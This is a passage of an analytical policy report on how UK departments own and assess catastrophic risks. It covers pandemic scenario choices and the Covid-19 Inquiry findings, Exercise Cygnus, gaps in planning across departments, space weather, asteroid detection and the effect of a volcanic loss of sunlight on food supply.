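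The SARS scenario is also what Hood's cautious official might choose, since it had a real precedent and an expert committee behind it. Several departments later told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an unprecedented event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Hallett rejected this, because SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. The departments' argument looks like blame avoidance, but it is little evidence of why officials chose SARS a decade earlier, because the departments made it in 2023 before a public inquiry, where almost anyone would argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

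The record mostly fits selective attention by the department. It prepared scenarios for the pandemic it had long expected and for an outbreak it had already seen, but none for anything in between. It also left out the side effects of closing schools, workplaces and borders, which were mostly other ministries' responsibility. However, honest scientific error would look much the same. A scientist with no stake in the department could have written both scenarios if they believed that influenza was the main danger and that diseases like SARS die out on their own.

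### Interest, method and error

Hallett found five flaws in the way the UK assessed risk before the pandemic. For each flaw, the middle column of this table gives the main explanation in the evidence. The last column is inference about what departmental interest might have added, and is not one of Hallett's findings.

| Flaw | Evidence on how it arose | Possible role of departmental interest |
|---|---|---|
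| Reliance on a single pandemic scenario, influenza | One scenario per group of risks; little central capacity for more; expert agreement on influenza | A single scenario also means less work for the owner |
| Planning to cope with a disease, not to stop its spread | A shared assumption that mass illness was unavoidable | Prevention would have required a large standing operation |
| Neglect of interconnected risks | A method built around single emergencies | Much of the knock-on harm fell to other departments |
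| Neglect of long-term risks and vulnerable people | Vague definitions in Cabinet Office guidance | Little sign either way |
| Weak links between the assessment and the country's actual capabilities | Officials assessed risks without properly working out what a response would need | A fuller assessment would have exposed the owner's own gaps |

The evidence about method is the strongest. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that the unit "did not realistically have the capacity". She also argued that nobody can plan for everything, and that a good assessment identifies capabilities which officials can quickly adapt. That is a reasonable defence of having few scenarios, but a weaker one of these two, because neither led anyone to consider contact tracing on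 the scale of a pandemic. It is also hard to blame a department entirely for submitting one scenario when the centre wanted only one.

In Hallett's account, criticism reached senior people but changed little. In 2010 Dame Deirdre Hine, who had reviewed the response to swine flu, recorded unease that people might read a worst-case scenario as a prediction. In October 2013 Sir Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to the Prime Minister that officials used the national assessment only "variably" to drive decisions about prevention, but he still recommended approving it. Walport raised the point with Cabinet Office officials twice more in 2014 and told the Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record". In 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment called supporting prevention decisions admirable but did not want this to make the document less agile.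 This account does not depend on a health official protecting a budget.

There is also good evidence of groupthink. Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018 to 2021, called the assumption that nobody could mitigate a pandemic a failure of "doctrine". His predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed. Both had run the department, so it suited them to blame a shared way of thinking rather than their own decisions. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, only "half" agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic but had been right to plan for what to do if everything else failed. Hargreaves told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that there had been no significant minority warning about coronaviruses for the government to ignore.

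The Civil Contingencies Secretariat commissioned the first external review of the NSRA from the Royal Academy of Engineering in January 2021. The Academy interviewed risk owners and users of the assessment, and collected 17 case studies from industry and elsewhere. It found that officials could place too much weight on a single scenario, and that the impact of events in recent memory was easier to judge than the impact of unprecedented ones. The process also rested on assumptions that officials may never have explained to the departments, including that planning for a severe emergency would also cover milder, more likely versions. The Academy thought officials should question that assumption. It recommended more outside expertise to reduce groupthink, and observed that the quality of a challenge often depends on who is present.

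These findings are about method, as were the secretariat's questions to the Royal Academy of Engineering. The Academy's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023), which it submitted to the government in 2021, reproduces the questions about scenarios, such as whether to use several for each risk and whether to show the harm before and after countermeasures. The Academy could go beyond the questions where it saw reason to, but a review on these terms was still unlikely to catch a department softening a scenario to save itself work. That the review doesn't mention this practice is therefore only weak evidence that departments don't do it.

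### Direct evidence of softening or inflating

There is little direct evidence that the influenza and coronavirus scenarios were deliberately distorted. Direct proof would be something like an official's admission, or a draft that became milder after a meeting about money. Hallett's chapter on risk assessment contains no such case, and the Academy's list of faults doesn't include one either.

The testimony on the other side is not strong either. Hargreaves told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that the process was "pleasingly free of any sense of political interference". He was responsible for the process and had been in the job for about six weeks. Lord Browne, a member of the committee and a former minister in several departments, said he would have been horrified if officials had sent off such an assessment without his seeing it. Hargreaves answered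 that ministers could quite properly influence outcomes, but that he saw them taking accountability seriously and not interfering. The exchange was about ministers, who come in near the end, long after officials have made most of the choices about variant and severity.

The most suspicious claim is that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The national risk assessments repeated it between 2008 and 2019, and nobody corrected it in ten years of review. Hallett asked for the plan, did not receive it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. The Inquiry did receive two interim plans by public health agencies, one for SARS from 2003 and one for MERS from 2014, but the MERS plan was for the agency's internal use only. The claim made the department look readier than it was, which would suit an official trying to avoid blame. But the 2003 document was meant to be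 used alongside the health departments' own SARS plans, so officials may have believed that those plans existed and copied the sentence from one edition to the next.

Hallett also quotes a February 2022 government review that found departments were at times reluctant to take responsibility for novel crises. This is official evidence that departments act on their own interests, but it concerns who takes charge of a crisis rather than how scenarios are drafted.

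Government files may contain better evidence. A researcher with access could compare each department's first drafts with the versions that came back from the expert groups, and check whether the revisions followed the department's spending bids. The NSRA is classified, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

### What changed after the pandemic

By November 2020 Hargreaves's unit was turning the influenza entry into one for pandemics in general. He told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that it would keep a separate, lower-ranked entry for diseases such as Ebola, whose outbreaks officials still expected to end quickly. The 2022 NSRA contained broader scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases, and risk owners received new guidance to consider vulnerable groups. Hallett welcomed both changes but found that this edition still did not appear to cover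 interconnected risks. In July 2024 Hallett recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and instead assess a wider range for each kind of risk, along with the scope for prevention, the combined effects of different emergencies and the country's capacity to respond.

The Royal Academy of Engineering reported that the government adopted many of its 13 recommendations in the 2021–22 assessment. When the government responded to the Inquiry in January 2025, an Academy trustee said the Academy was pleased with the progress, although it was judging the uptake of its own advice. One recommendation was to assess chronic risks separately, and by June 2025 the UK Government was describing the NSRA as an assessment of acute risks only.

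The move to rolling updates also matches the Academy's advice. Flood risk changes more slowly than a two-year cycle and cyber risk changes much faster, so a fixed timetable suits neither. The Academy wanted a near miss or a major event, at home or abroad, to trigger a review of the relevant scenarios. With rolling updates, a department that learns something new has less excuse to wait for the next edition, though it still has to decide whether the new information is worth an update.

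Assessments now face stronger outside scrutiny, at least formally, because specialist panels with independent chairs review each one. But the department that owns the risk still writes the first draft, whereas some other countries give the assessment to a body that will not have to carry out the plan.

Progress towards several scenarios per risk is harder to judge from outside. Most entries in the 2026 register are standalone risks, so a single scenario still seems to be the norm in the public edition. The register's pandemic scenario assumes that the same share of people will fall ill as in the 2014 influenza scenario.

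Requiring departments to submit a proper range of scenarios would probably limit their discretion more than another panel would. Officials who preferred the mild version would have to submit the harsh one beside it, and planners could see how much the choice mattered. The department would still decide where the range stopped. In 2019, for example, a health official could have offered three sizes of SARS outbreak without including a pandemic. Reviewers would need to ask what lies beyond the harshest case and why the department left it out.

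The Royal Academy of Engineering's most radical proposal was to rank risks by impact and preparedness and give much less weight to likelihood. It suggested a pilot with several variations of one risk. This ranking would spare departments from guessing the probability of events that have never happened, and it would reveal gaps in preparation. But departments that scored their own preparedness would have a new reason to overstate it, so after the missing SARS plan, someone outside the department should probably do the scoring.

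## What goes unplanned when one department leads: the Covid-19 pandemic

Before 2020, pandemic influenza had a lead department, a severe planning scenario and the top place on the government's list of civil emergencies. Hallett recounts that when Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing described contingency plans and a work programme to keep them up to date. But a pandemic that makes half the population ill also affects schools, borders, care homes, funerals and jobs, and other departments or local councils were responsible for most of these. When Covid-19 arrived, few of those bodies had a plan that fitted it.

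### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

In October 2016 the government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. The exercise's final report warned that the UK's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic", according to Peters in *Lloyd*, a news story on the Covid-19 Inquiry's hearings. The Inquiry also heard that Whitehall kept the lessons secret from local government, but the secrecy cannot have been total, because the local government ministry ran four pandemic workshops with local emergency planners in early 2018.

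The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus. In February 2017 a subcommittee of the National Security Council commissioned a programme of work that used them, which a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took forward. Officials recorded the status of each lesson in a document dated 26 June 2020, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation*. The full text, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released, lists eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress.

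The government assessed its own progress in the middle of a pandemic, so the count of completed lessons is probably too high. For example, officials marked a lesson on surge arrangements in the health service as complete because NHS England had produced two internal briefing papers for the Chief Medical Officer. But in November 2019 the NHS was still developing the guidance that hospitals would have used.

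Some of the work was still useful. Officials drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. The transport department wrote an influenza plan in June 2017, Defra reviewed staff absence with the water companies, and the prison service reviewed its readiness.

Departments left unfinished some work they could do alone and completed some work they shared, which complicates the case against the lead-department model. Two of the unfinished lessons were about antiviral drugs and involved only health bodies, while several departments together completed work on staff absence and on mapping what volunteers could do.

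When Covid-19 arrived, however, there was no pandemic "concept of operations", a single account of what each organisation would do and how they would work together. Cygnus had shown the need for one. Officials left it until last because it was supposed to combine the other plans. They made it the priority for the following year, then paused it for Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

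### Schools, borders, care homes and jobs

Alex Thomas, a former senior civil servant at the Institute for Government, a think tank, assessed the other departments' planning in *Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry* (Thomas, 2023). The report described an "accountability gap" in departments other than the lead as one of the most serious problems of the pandemic. Thomas wrote it without reviewing the departments' own statements to the Inquiry, but the Cygnus record supports much of it. The table combines the two sources.

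| Consequence | Who would have had to plan for it | State of planning when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| School closures | Education department | Legal power drafted; study of the effects on society unfinished |
| Disruption at borders | Home Office, transport department, Foreign Office | No assessment of the likely impact in Cygnus |
| Pressure on social care | Health department, with councils | Policy paper written; guidance for care providers paused |
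| Excess deaths | Six departments and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat | Draft framework; shortfalls already reported |
| Lost jobs and income | Treasury, tax authority, work and pensions department | No assessment of what a lockdown would cost; support schemes improvised |

The education department had no plan for a coronavirus pandemic and assumed that schools would stay open in any pandemic. Its policy, from a 2011 plan for influenza, allowed closures only for local reasons such as staff shortages. Officials had therefore worked on ways to keep schools open, such as bringing in retired staff. Thomas recounts that the government abandoned this approach over a weekend in mid-March 2020, when teachers and parents were close to acting on their own. Officials did quickly define the key workers whose children could still attend.

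One lesson from Cygnus, more than three years earlier, was that the education department should study how closing schools would affect society. The department helped draft a clause for the influenza bill that would give ministers the power to close schools. But by 2020 the government had not worked out what closures would do to children or to their parents' jobs.

There was even less planning for borders. Participants in Cygnus assumed that British people abroad would try to come home only for medical care. In the exercise, "repatriation" meant bringing back the bodies of people who had died overseas. Emma Reed, a health department official, told the Inquiry she was not aware of any discussion about planning for self-isolation, border closures or mass quarantine, according to NHS Providers' *Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 week 3*.

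No department fully owned border measures as part of the pandemic risk, because the health department had the duty to prepare for a pandemic and the Home Office had most of the means. School closures were more clearly owned. The education department had the means and, after Exercise Cygnus, the task, but it had not finished the work when Covid-19 arrived.

Social care does not fit the argument about ownership well, because the health department is responsible for care policy in England, so nobody needed to direct another ministry to finish the planning. The department commissioned advice from the directors of adult social services, who received the result in spring 2018. It also drafted a strategy for community care and was still collecting comments on it in February 2019. It then paused the work and moved the staff to preparations for leaving the European Union.

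Planning for excess deaths, meaning deaths above the usual number, shows the more familiar problem of slow progress when departments share work. In November 2019, about a month before the first cluster of cases appeared in Wuhan, members of the readiness board heard that capabilities in some areas were probably well below what the plans assumed. After three years, the departments involved had a draft framework that still needed work.

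The Treasury is the best counterexample. Thomas rated its early schemes to pay furloughed workers, support the self-employed and lend to businesses among the government's best decisions of the period. Some people in Whitehall, especially in the Treasury, conclude that departments not in the lead gain little from extensive preparation and should concentrate on reacting quickly. Thomas disagreed, and noted that the National Risk Register does not follow this approach.

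The Treasury's success is hard to generalise from. It could send money through the existing tax and benefit system, whereas a school cannot set up remote teaching for every pupil over a weekend. The Treasury's improvisation also worked less well later in the year. It kept expecting the pandemic to end sooner than the government's health advisers did, so it left known faults in the support schemes and announced an extension of furlough very late. In summer 2020 it also subsidised restaurant meals, which was at odds with the scientific advisers' view of the risk of a second wave.

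### How ownership weakens everyone else's planning

Every other department still has a formal duty to prepare for its own part in a risk, but in practice that duty carries much less weight than the lead department's. The health secretary has to answer for the pandemic entry, while an education secretary answers for exams and school places and will rarely be asked about pandemics until one happens. Officials in that position can easily assume that the health department is handling the risk.

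Thomas quotes no education official who admits to thinking this way, and overwork would produce the same neglect. The debate about whether it is worthwhile for departments other than the lead to prepare is the nearest thing to direct evidence. It at least shows that some officials regard the duty as optional.

Other departments also tend to plan for the lead department's version of the emergency. Reed told the Inquiry that the health department expected a new infectious disease to stay within health settings. A Home Office official who accepted that view had nothing to plan for. For influenza, departments accepted a scenario of mass illness, so the transport department planned for 30–50% of staff to be absent. Departments prepared for the disease's effects on their workforce but hardly at all for the measures the government might take to stop it.

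The health department could not have fixed this alone. Hallett gives the example of health infrastructure at the border. The health department would have to direct the Home Office to build it, and the foreign and trade ministries might reasonably object. The Treasury might also reasonably object to the cost of generous economic support in a pandemic. The health department has no authority to settle either dispute. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that no single department can "own" a risk of this kind, and Hallett agreed.

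Someone still has to add up the effects across departments. If the government closes schools, some nurses and lorry drivers have to stay at home with their children, so hospitals lose staff and shops receive fewer deliveries. The Treasury may have to pay parents who cannot work. The education department can count the lost lessons, the health department the lost shifts and the transport department the missing drivers. Even if all three counts are right, nobody will know whether closing schools is worth it unless someone considers the effects together.

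The Civil Contingencies Secretariat was the obvious body to bring departments' plans together, but it could not audit them. In July 2019 the government also disbanded the ministerial subcommittee that had commissioned the work after Cygnus. Thomas found that it was then unclear who was ultimately accountable for acting on biological risks.

Hallett added two practical objections. Preparing every department for a pandemic is a huge job for a ministry that also runs health policy day to day. And because a pandemic crosses the UK's internal borders, the department in charge must be able to coordinate with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For these reasons, Hallett called for abolishing the model for such emergencies.

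### From the health department to Downing Street

In January and February 2020 the health department led the response, as the plans intended. SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, first met on 22 January, and COBR first met on 24 January. Thomas understood that Hancock chaired the early COBR meetings. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair one until 2 March. Around 17 March the government set up four groups of ministers to oversee different parts of the response, and during the lockdown Johnson met daily with a small group of senior ministers and officials. Hallett found that by then the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office were leading in practice, although the health department was still formally the lead department for pandemic preparedness in England.

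The handover was disorderly. Decisions moved from COBR to Johnson's own meetings and then to committees, often chaired by the minister whose progress they were meant to check. One participant in SAGE described the centre of government as a "void of decision making". Thomas's colleagues heard that Number 10 officials were for a time ordered not to speak to the Cabinet Office. The centre had no proper secretariat until a Covid Taskforce provided one in summer 2020, and the taskforce took some months to settle in.

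The missing concept of operations might have spared the government some of this, since its purpose was to set out who did what. Thomas also knew of no detailed guidance on when a Prime Minister should take over as chair of COBR. Thomas thought it defensible for a Secretary of State to chair at first, but believed a Prime Minister should step in once an emergency needs the whole government or the responsible department is not handling it well. In early 2020, judging whether either condition had been met depended heavily on what the health department told the centre of government.

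The Inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), examined these months. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat and that "misleading assurances" from the health department made matters worse. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in a statement quoted in Fosse 107's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of Covid pandemic threat*.

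The UK government introduced advisory restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. According to the report, modelling indicated that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave. This figure estimates the effect of delaying one decision by a week, not the effect of the lead-department model, because a government with a different model might have hesitated just as long.

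In a submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the health department defended itself by saying that there was inevitably very little data on a new virus between January and March 2020. That is partly fair, but a lack of data is a better excuse for a poor forecast than for a misleading assurance. The lead-department model probably contributed here, because the centre relied for its information on a department that would look bad if the country turned out to be unprepared.

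### The wrong disease, too little money or the wrong leader

Some of these failures might have happened whichever department had led. The most obvious rival explanation is that the government had prepared for influenza rather than a coronavirus. Thomas partly agreed, and blamed influenza planning for the shortage of protective equipment, the slow start to testing and the belief that lockdowns would be impossible. If officials believe that nobody can stop a disease from spreading, they have little reason to plan for closing schools or borders.

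The record of the devolved governments also supports this explanation. Scotland's 2018 risk assessment was largely the UK version with Scottish population figures put in, and Wales relied entirely on the UK assessment. Hallett criticised both for this. All three devolved governments had their own ministers, yet they misjudged the threat along with the UK government, which looks more like the result of a shared mistake than of one department's weakness.

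However, Cygnus was an influenza exercise, so the gaps it exposed in social care and in planning for excess deaths would have mattered in the pandemic that the government expected. It also led to the request to study school closures. Officials thought closures unlikely because they assumed the pandemic would be influenza, but that assumption does not explain why the study was still unfinished more than three years after it was requested.

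Lack of money explains other parts of the failure. Thomas argued that a long drive for efficiency had left public services with little spare capacity, and that they would have entered the pandemic in better shape without the spending restraint that began in 2010. Hospitals and care homes would have lacked spare capacity whichever department led the planning. But even a poor government can afford to have a few officials spend some months studying school closures.

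The shortage of staff is harder to reconcile with the view that the centre should have been in charge. In March 2019, 56 of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat's 94 staff were preparing for a no-deal Brexit. The secretariat was part of the Cabinet Office, so the centre dropped pandemic work as readily as the health department did.

The preparations for leaving the European Union, which displaced this work, involved many of the same departments in the same period. Thomas noted that the whole civil service worked through how its plans depended on each other, and this later helped Defra, the work and pensions department and the people designing business loans. So departments could plan together when ministers insisted. But leaving the European Union had a deadline and dominated politics, and it is hard to keep a Prime Minister interested for years in a pandemic that has no date.

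By contrast, the response to foot-and-mouth disease suggests that a lead department can learn from its mistakes when most of the work falls within its own remit. In 2001, slow detection let the disease spread widely among farm animals. The government then abolished the agriculture ministry, and its successor, Defra, set up a clear chain of command, ran regular exercises and more or less protected the budget. When the disease leaked from a laboratory in 2007, Defra detected and controlled it much faster. However, the two outbreaks started very differently, and Thomas, who used to work at Defra, may be inclined to think well of it.

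The gaps in planning had different causes. For borders, the main cause was probably the assumption that the pandemic would be influenza. In social care, the diversion of staff and a lack of spare capacity seem to have mattered more than the division between departments. The case against the lead-department model is strongest for school closures and excess deaths, where people had noticed the gap and the health department could not close it alone.

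### Exercise Pegasus in 2025

The government tested its new arrangements in autumn 2025 with Exercise Pegasus, led by the health department. A minister told the Lords that the exercise involved all four nations and thousands of participants (Westminster Brief, *Exercise Pegasus 2025*). Its three main days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, simulated the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it and then efforts to limit the harm (ministerial statement, Parallel Parliament, 2025). Ministers intended the lessons to apply to a range of diseases (UK Parliament, *Pandemic Preparedness*, 2025).

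The government has promised a full report by winter 2026 and had apparently not published it by early December. The UK government (2026) included some early findings in its pandemic strategy for England, published in March. Officials concluded that people needed to know more clearly who makes which decisions, especially at local level. They also stressed that departments must coordinate when deciding which front-line workers get scarce protective equipment. These findings are too general to show whether the education department or the Home Office arrived with a workable plan of its own.

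The Cabinet Office did have a pandemic concept of operations by then. It developed this in 2025, nine years after Cygnus showed the need for one, and is now revising it in light of Pegasus. In a separate reply to the Inquiry's second report, the UK government (2026) said similar documents were in draft for every catastrophic risk.

The health department remains the lead for pandemics. Under the new plans, a taskforce led by the Cabinet Office takes over coordination when a pandemic becomes a whole-system emergency. For example, the health department would at first decide which sectors get protective equipment, and the taskforce would decide once it was running. The government no longer has to invent the handover during a crisis, as it did in March 2020, but somebody still has to judge when to make it. Officials are still reviewing the points at which one phase should give way to the next.

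Other departments now have more explicit tasks. The education department is preparing for remote teaching, free school meals and support for vulnerable children, and every department is to review its pandemic plan and cost it in advance. The health department and the Cabinet Office are also to bring departments together to assess how measures such as stay-at-home advice would affect education, the economy and mental health. This assessment, which the government has given itself until 2030 to complete, comes closest to making someone responsible for considering the combined effects.

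## Risks that match no department's remit, and how some gained an owner

Before Covid-19, it was clear which ministry should lead on a pandemic. Solar storms and asteroids are harder to assign because they match no ministry's everyday work. Even so, solar storms have gained an owner in the United Kingdom, and asteroids have gained one in the United States. How that happened helps in judging three other risks whose ownership is still in doubt.

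### Severe space weather in the UK

Eruptions on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field, drive unwanted currents through power lines, and disrupt satellites, radio and aircraft electronics. The largest solar storm on record, the Carrington event of September 1859, gave telegraph operators electric shocks and started small fires. A weaker storm in March 1989 left six million people in Canada without power for nine hours.

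British planners prepare for one or two weeks of extreme solar activity, including at least one storm of roughly Carrington size, according to the National Audit Office's audit for Parliament, *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026). Such a storm could disrupt air travel for several weeks and cut off power in some areas for up to a day, or for months where it damaged transformers. The Met Office estimated the cost to the UK at about £9 billion, and in 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5–25%.

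For 50 years governments had left electromagnetic pulses to the armed forces, whose concern was a nuclear weapon exploded at high altitude. Solar storms were not accepted as a problem for civil authorities too until 2008, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing Threats* (2012).

The committee tried to find out who was in charge and had more trouble than usual assembling witnesses. The energy department was responsible for energy security, the Home Office for terrorism, the Ministry of Defence for weapons and the Cabinet Office for civil emergencies. The Ministry of Defence said that its chief scientific adviser had no responsibility in this area, and a minister later apologised for the misunderstanding. David Kerridge of the British Geological Survey said that scientists had set up an expert group on their own initiative, but that they needed "a customer" in government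 to ask for the work.

John Tesh of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat said the secretariat would advise the Prime Minister on who should lead in a crisis, based mainly on where the impact was largest. He hoped to identify a lead department within two or three months, once scientists had worked out what a severe storm would do. Charles Hendry, an energy minister, called the arrangements one of the most seamless examples of government he had seen.

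The House of Commons Defence Committee replied that it was "not good enough" to wait and see where the greatest impact fell. Tesh had a point, since officials can hardly choose between the energy and transport departments without knowing whether a storm would mainly damage the grid or ground aircraft. But the scientists who could tell them were waiting for a department to commission the work, so holding off on naming an owner until the results arrived might have delayed both for a very long time.

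Silicon UK's *UK Government Details Solar Storm Preparations* reports that the Ministry of Defence prepared the government's response in consultation with other departments. In the UK government's *Oral statement to Parliament* (2012), the Defence Secretary said he had "an obvious and specific interest" in the threat of a nuclear pulse, and described a solar storm as natural and impossible to prevent. Both hazards can damage power systems, but only the nuclear pulse clearly fell within his department's remit.

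Officials listed space weather as a risk before they settled who owned it. The National Audit Office dates the listing to 2011. That date apparently refers to the classified assessment, because MPs were still waiting for the public edition in February 2012. The Met Office opened a round-the-clock space weather centre in 2014. In 2021 the business and energy department published a strategy that made 12 broad commitments but set no target level of resilience and provided no extra money.

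In the UK Government's 2023 list of lead departments, the Met Office identifies and assesses the risk of space weather, and three departments share prevention, response and recovery. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) leads on satellites, the transport department on aviation and the energy department on the electricity network. The entry names no coordinator, unlike the one for ordinary storms. The energy department coordinated anyway until April 2025, when DSIT took over. The government formalised the transfer that December.

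Coordination has been weak. The energy department had the equivalent of half a full-time official working on it, and DSIT now has two. The energy department told the National Audit Office that it struggled to get senior officials to attend the steering group regularly. When it asked other departments for their response plans in 2023 and 2024, it received limited replies. The auditors found no evidence that the steering group met between December 2024 and November 2025, while responsibility for the risk was moving between departments. They also found that some officials were confused about their own departments' responsibilities.

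One part of the risk still has no owner. Particles from the Sun can damage micro-electronics, the tiny circuits inside most modern equipment, and scientists are unsure which infrastructure is most vulnerable. The energy department began trying to settle who was responsible for this in August 2023, but by March 2026 neither it nor DSIT had found a policy team willing to assess the danger and plan for it.

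In November 2025 airlines grounded around 6,000 aircraft for repairs after a computer malfunction, which the manufacturer blamed on solar radiation, made one lose altitude. Officials have listed, scored and assigned the wider risk that includes damage to micro-electronics, but no department owns that part of it. Almost every sector uses computer chips, so each department can see the problem as mostly someone else's.

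### What the Met Office had that the departments lacked

The Met Office could take on the assessment fairly easily because the work resembled what it already did. It had forecasters, a warning service and a parent department that would pay. The space weather centre's budget rose from £3.7 million in 2024–25 to £6.7 million the following year, and should average £11.2 million a year from 2026–27. The scientists had already organised themselves, and they could base a scenario on a real event, the 1859 storm. Pressure from MPs probably helped too, although the government was already assessing the risk when the Defence Committee began its inquiry.

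Departments had no similar head start on the response. The National Audit Office found the most mature plans in electricity and aviation, which already had relevant engineering standards or safety procedures. National Grid has required new transformers to withstand these currents since 2003, and airlines have long had procedures for losing radio contact. Elsewhere, officials attributed missing plans to competing priorities, a lack of staff or money, and poor links with the sector.

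DSIT also had reasons to want the coordinating role. It oversees the Met Office and makes civil space policy. Space weather was also a large part of its case for five packages of spending bids in 2025, which have since been approved.

### Asteroid impacts in the United States

The American space agency, NASA, became responsible for finding dangerous asteroids because Congress repeatedly told it to. In 1994, the year that fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, the House of Representatives' science committee asked NASA how it would catalogue large objects that come near the Earth. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across, which are big enough to cause a global catastrophe, within ten years. It reported in 2011 that it had found more than 90% of them.

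Congress set a harder target in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. It made detecting near-Earth objects one of NASA's legal purposes and gave the agency 15 years to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across, which are large enough to devastate a region.

The law came with little money. In 2007 NASA told Congress that it could not afford a new survey programme, and in 2009 it was spending only about $4 million a year on the problem. In those years the smaller asteroids were arguably still an orphaned risk, because their named owner, NASA, had a duty to find them but not enough money to do it.

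NASA's spending on near-Earth objects reached about $40 million a year by 2014. That year its inspector general found that one official was managing a loose collection of projects, and that the agency had found only about 10% of the objects covered by its 2005 target. NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016 to bring the work together, and Congress wrote the office into law in 2022.

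In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. But NASA missed the deadline in the 2005 law, having found only about 40% of the objects by the end of 2020. It is building a space telescope to find the rest faster and has committed to launching it by June 2028.

NASA cannot evacuate a city, so in 2008 Congress also told the White House science office to work out how the government would issue warnings and which agency should protect the country. The office replied in 2010 with a plan that built on existing roles. NASA would detect a threatening near-Earth object and raise the alarm, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency would pass the warning on within the United States.

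Congress could assign an owner because it could put a duty into law and later vote money for it, whereas the Defence Committee in London could only make recommendations. Congress also chose an agency that already employed astronomers and gave it a target that anyone could check. Without the 90% figure, the inspector general would have found it much harder to show that NASA was failing.

However, asteroids are easier to deal with than most catastrophic risks. Astronomers can catalogue them, which is possible for few other such risks, and calculate their paths decades ahead. With enough warning, it may be possible to deflect them.

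The UK has no equivalent arrangement, and its 2023 list of lead departments has no entry for asteroids. The collision with Dimorphos suggests that a country can plan for a large meteor strike, at least if it works with others. Hargreaves had defended leaving out that risk partly because there was little to plan.

### A worldwide food shortfall after a loss of sunlight

A very large volcanic eruption can put enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere to dim sunlight around the world for a year or more. Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, and harvests failed the next summer in parts of Europe and North America. Soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could block more sunlight, and for longer.

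The table follows the effects of such an eruption through the UK Government's 2023 list, using the leads for England where responsibility is devolved.

| Effect | Entry in the list | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ash closes airspace | Volcanic eruptions resulting in disrupted air traffic | Met Office identifies the risk; transport department does the rest |
| Volcanic gases pollute the air | Poor air quality | Defra, or the health department if the response is mainly medical |
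| Food imports shrink | Disruption of food supply | Defra |
| Famine and unrest abroad | Emergencies overseas | Foreign Office; the affected country leads recovery |
| Crops fail on several continents at once | None | None |

Volcanic eruptions are named only as a problem for air traffic. This probably reflects the 2010 ash cloud, which did little harm to food supplies. The transport department could do everything its entry requires without considering how an eruption would affect harvests.

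The government would probably say that Defra already owns food supply, whatever disrupts it. It has long defended this kind of planning, and wrote in 2010, in a passage quoted by the House of Commons Defence Committee, that it planned for the consequences of emergencies "no matter what the cause". This approach saves effort because empty shelves need much the same response whether a strike or a software failure caused them. But the committee rejected the argument in the case of electromagnetic pulses, because it found that general plans for blackouts were not sufficient.

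The argument is weaker still for a loss of sunlight, because an ordinary plan for food disruption can assume that somebody else has food to sell. Suppose a country grows 60% of its food and imports 40%. If a supplier of a tenth of its food fails, traders can replace most of the loss from elsewhere. Now suppose that dim summers cut the home harvest by 30% and that exporting countries, which are also short, halve their sales:

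Food available = (60% × 0.7) + (40% × 0.5) = 62% of normal

These figures are invented, but they show how the problem divides. Of the missing 38 percentage points, 18 come from farms at home and 20 from lost imports. Defra could help farmers change crops or divert animal feed to people. The foreign and trade ministries would have to persuade other governments to keep exporting, and the Treasury and the welfare department would have to help poor households afford the remaining food. Food supply is also devolved, so four governments would be responsible for the problem while competing for the same imports.

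Low likelihood does not explain the gap very well. In *Nature* in 2022, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of an eruption on Tambora's scale this century at about one in six. At a constant rate, that is about 0.9% over five years. Even if only one in a hundred such eruptions caused a worldwide food shortage, the five-year chance of a shortage from this cause would be about 0.009%, which is still above the floor of 0.005% in the 2014 and 2016 national assessments.

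There is little sign of local preparation either. Since September 2024 the Cabinet Office and the housing ministry have been assessing how well local emergency planners could cope with various problems. Their list includes fuel, water supply, telecommunications and excess deaths, but not food.

The public record does not list a loss of sunlight as a cause, and responsibility for its effects is split among several departments. The worldwide food shortage itself appears to have no owner, because Defra has a general duty towards food supply but few of the means that would matter most. A classified assessment could change this judgement. If officials have examined the scenario and found it too unlikely, they could say so without revealing much that would help an enemy.

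### Ecosystem collapse

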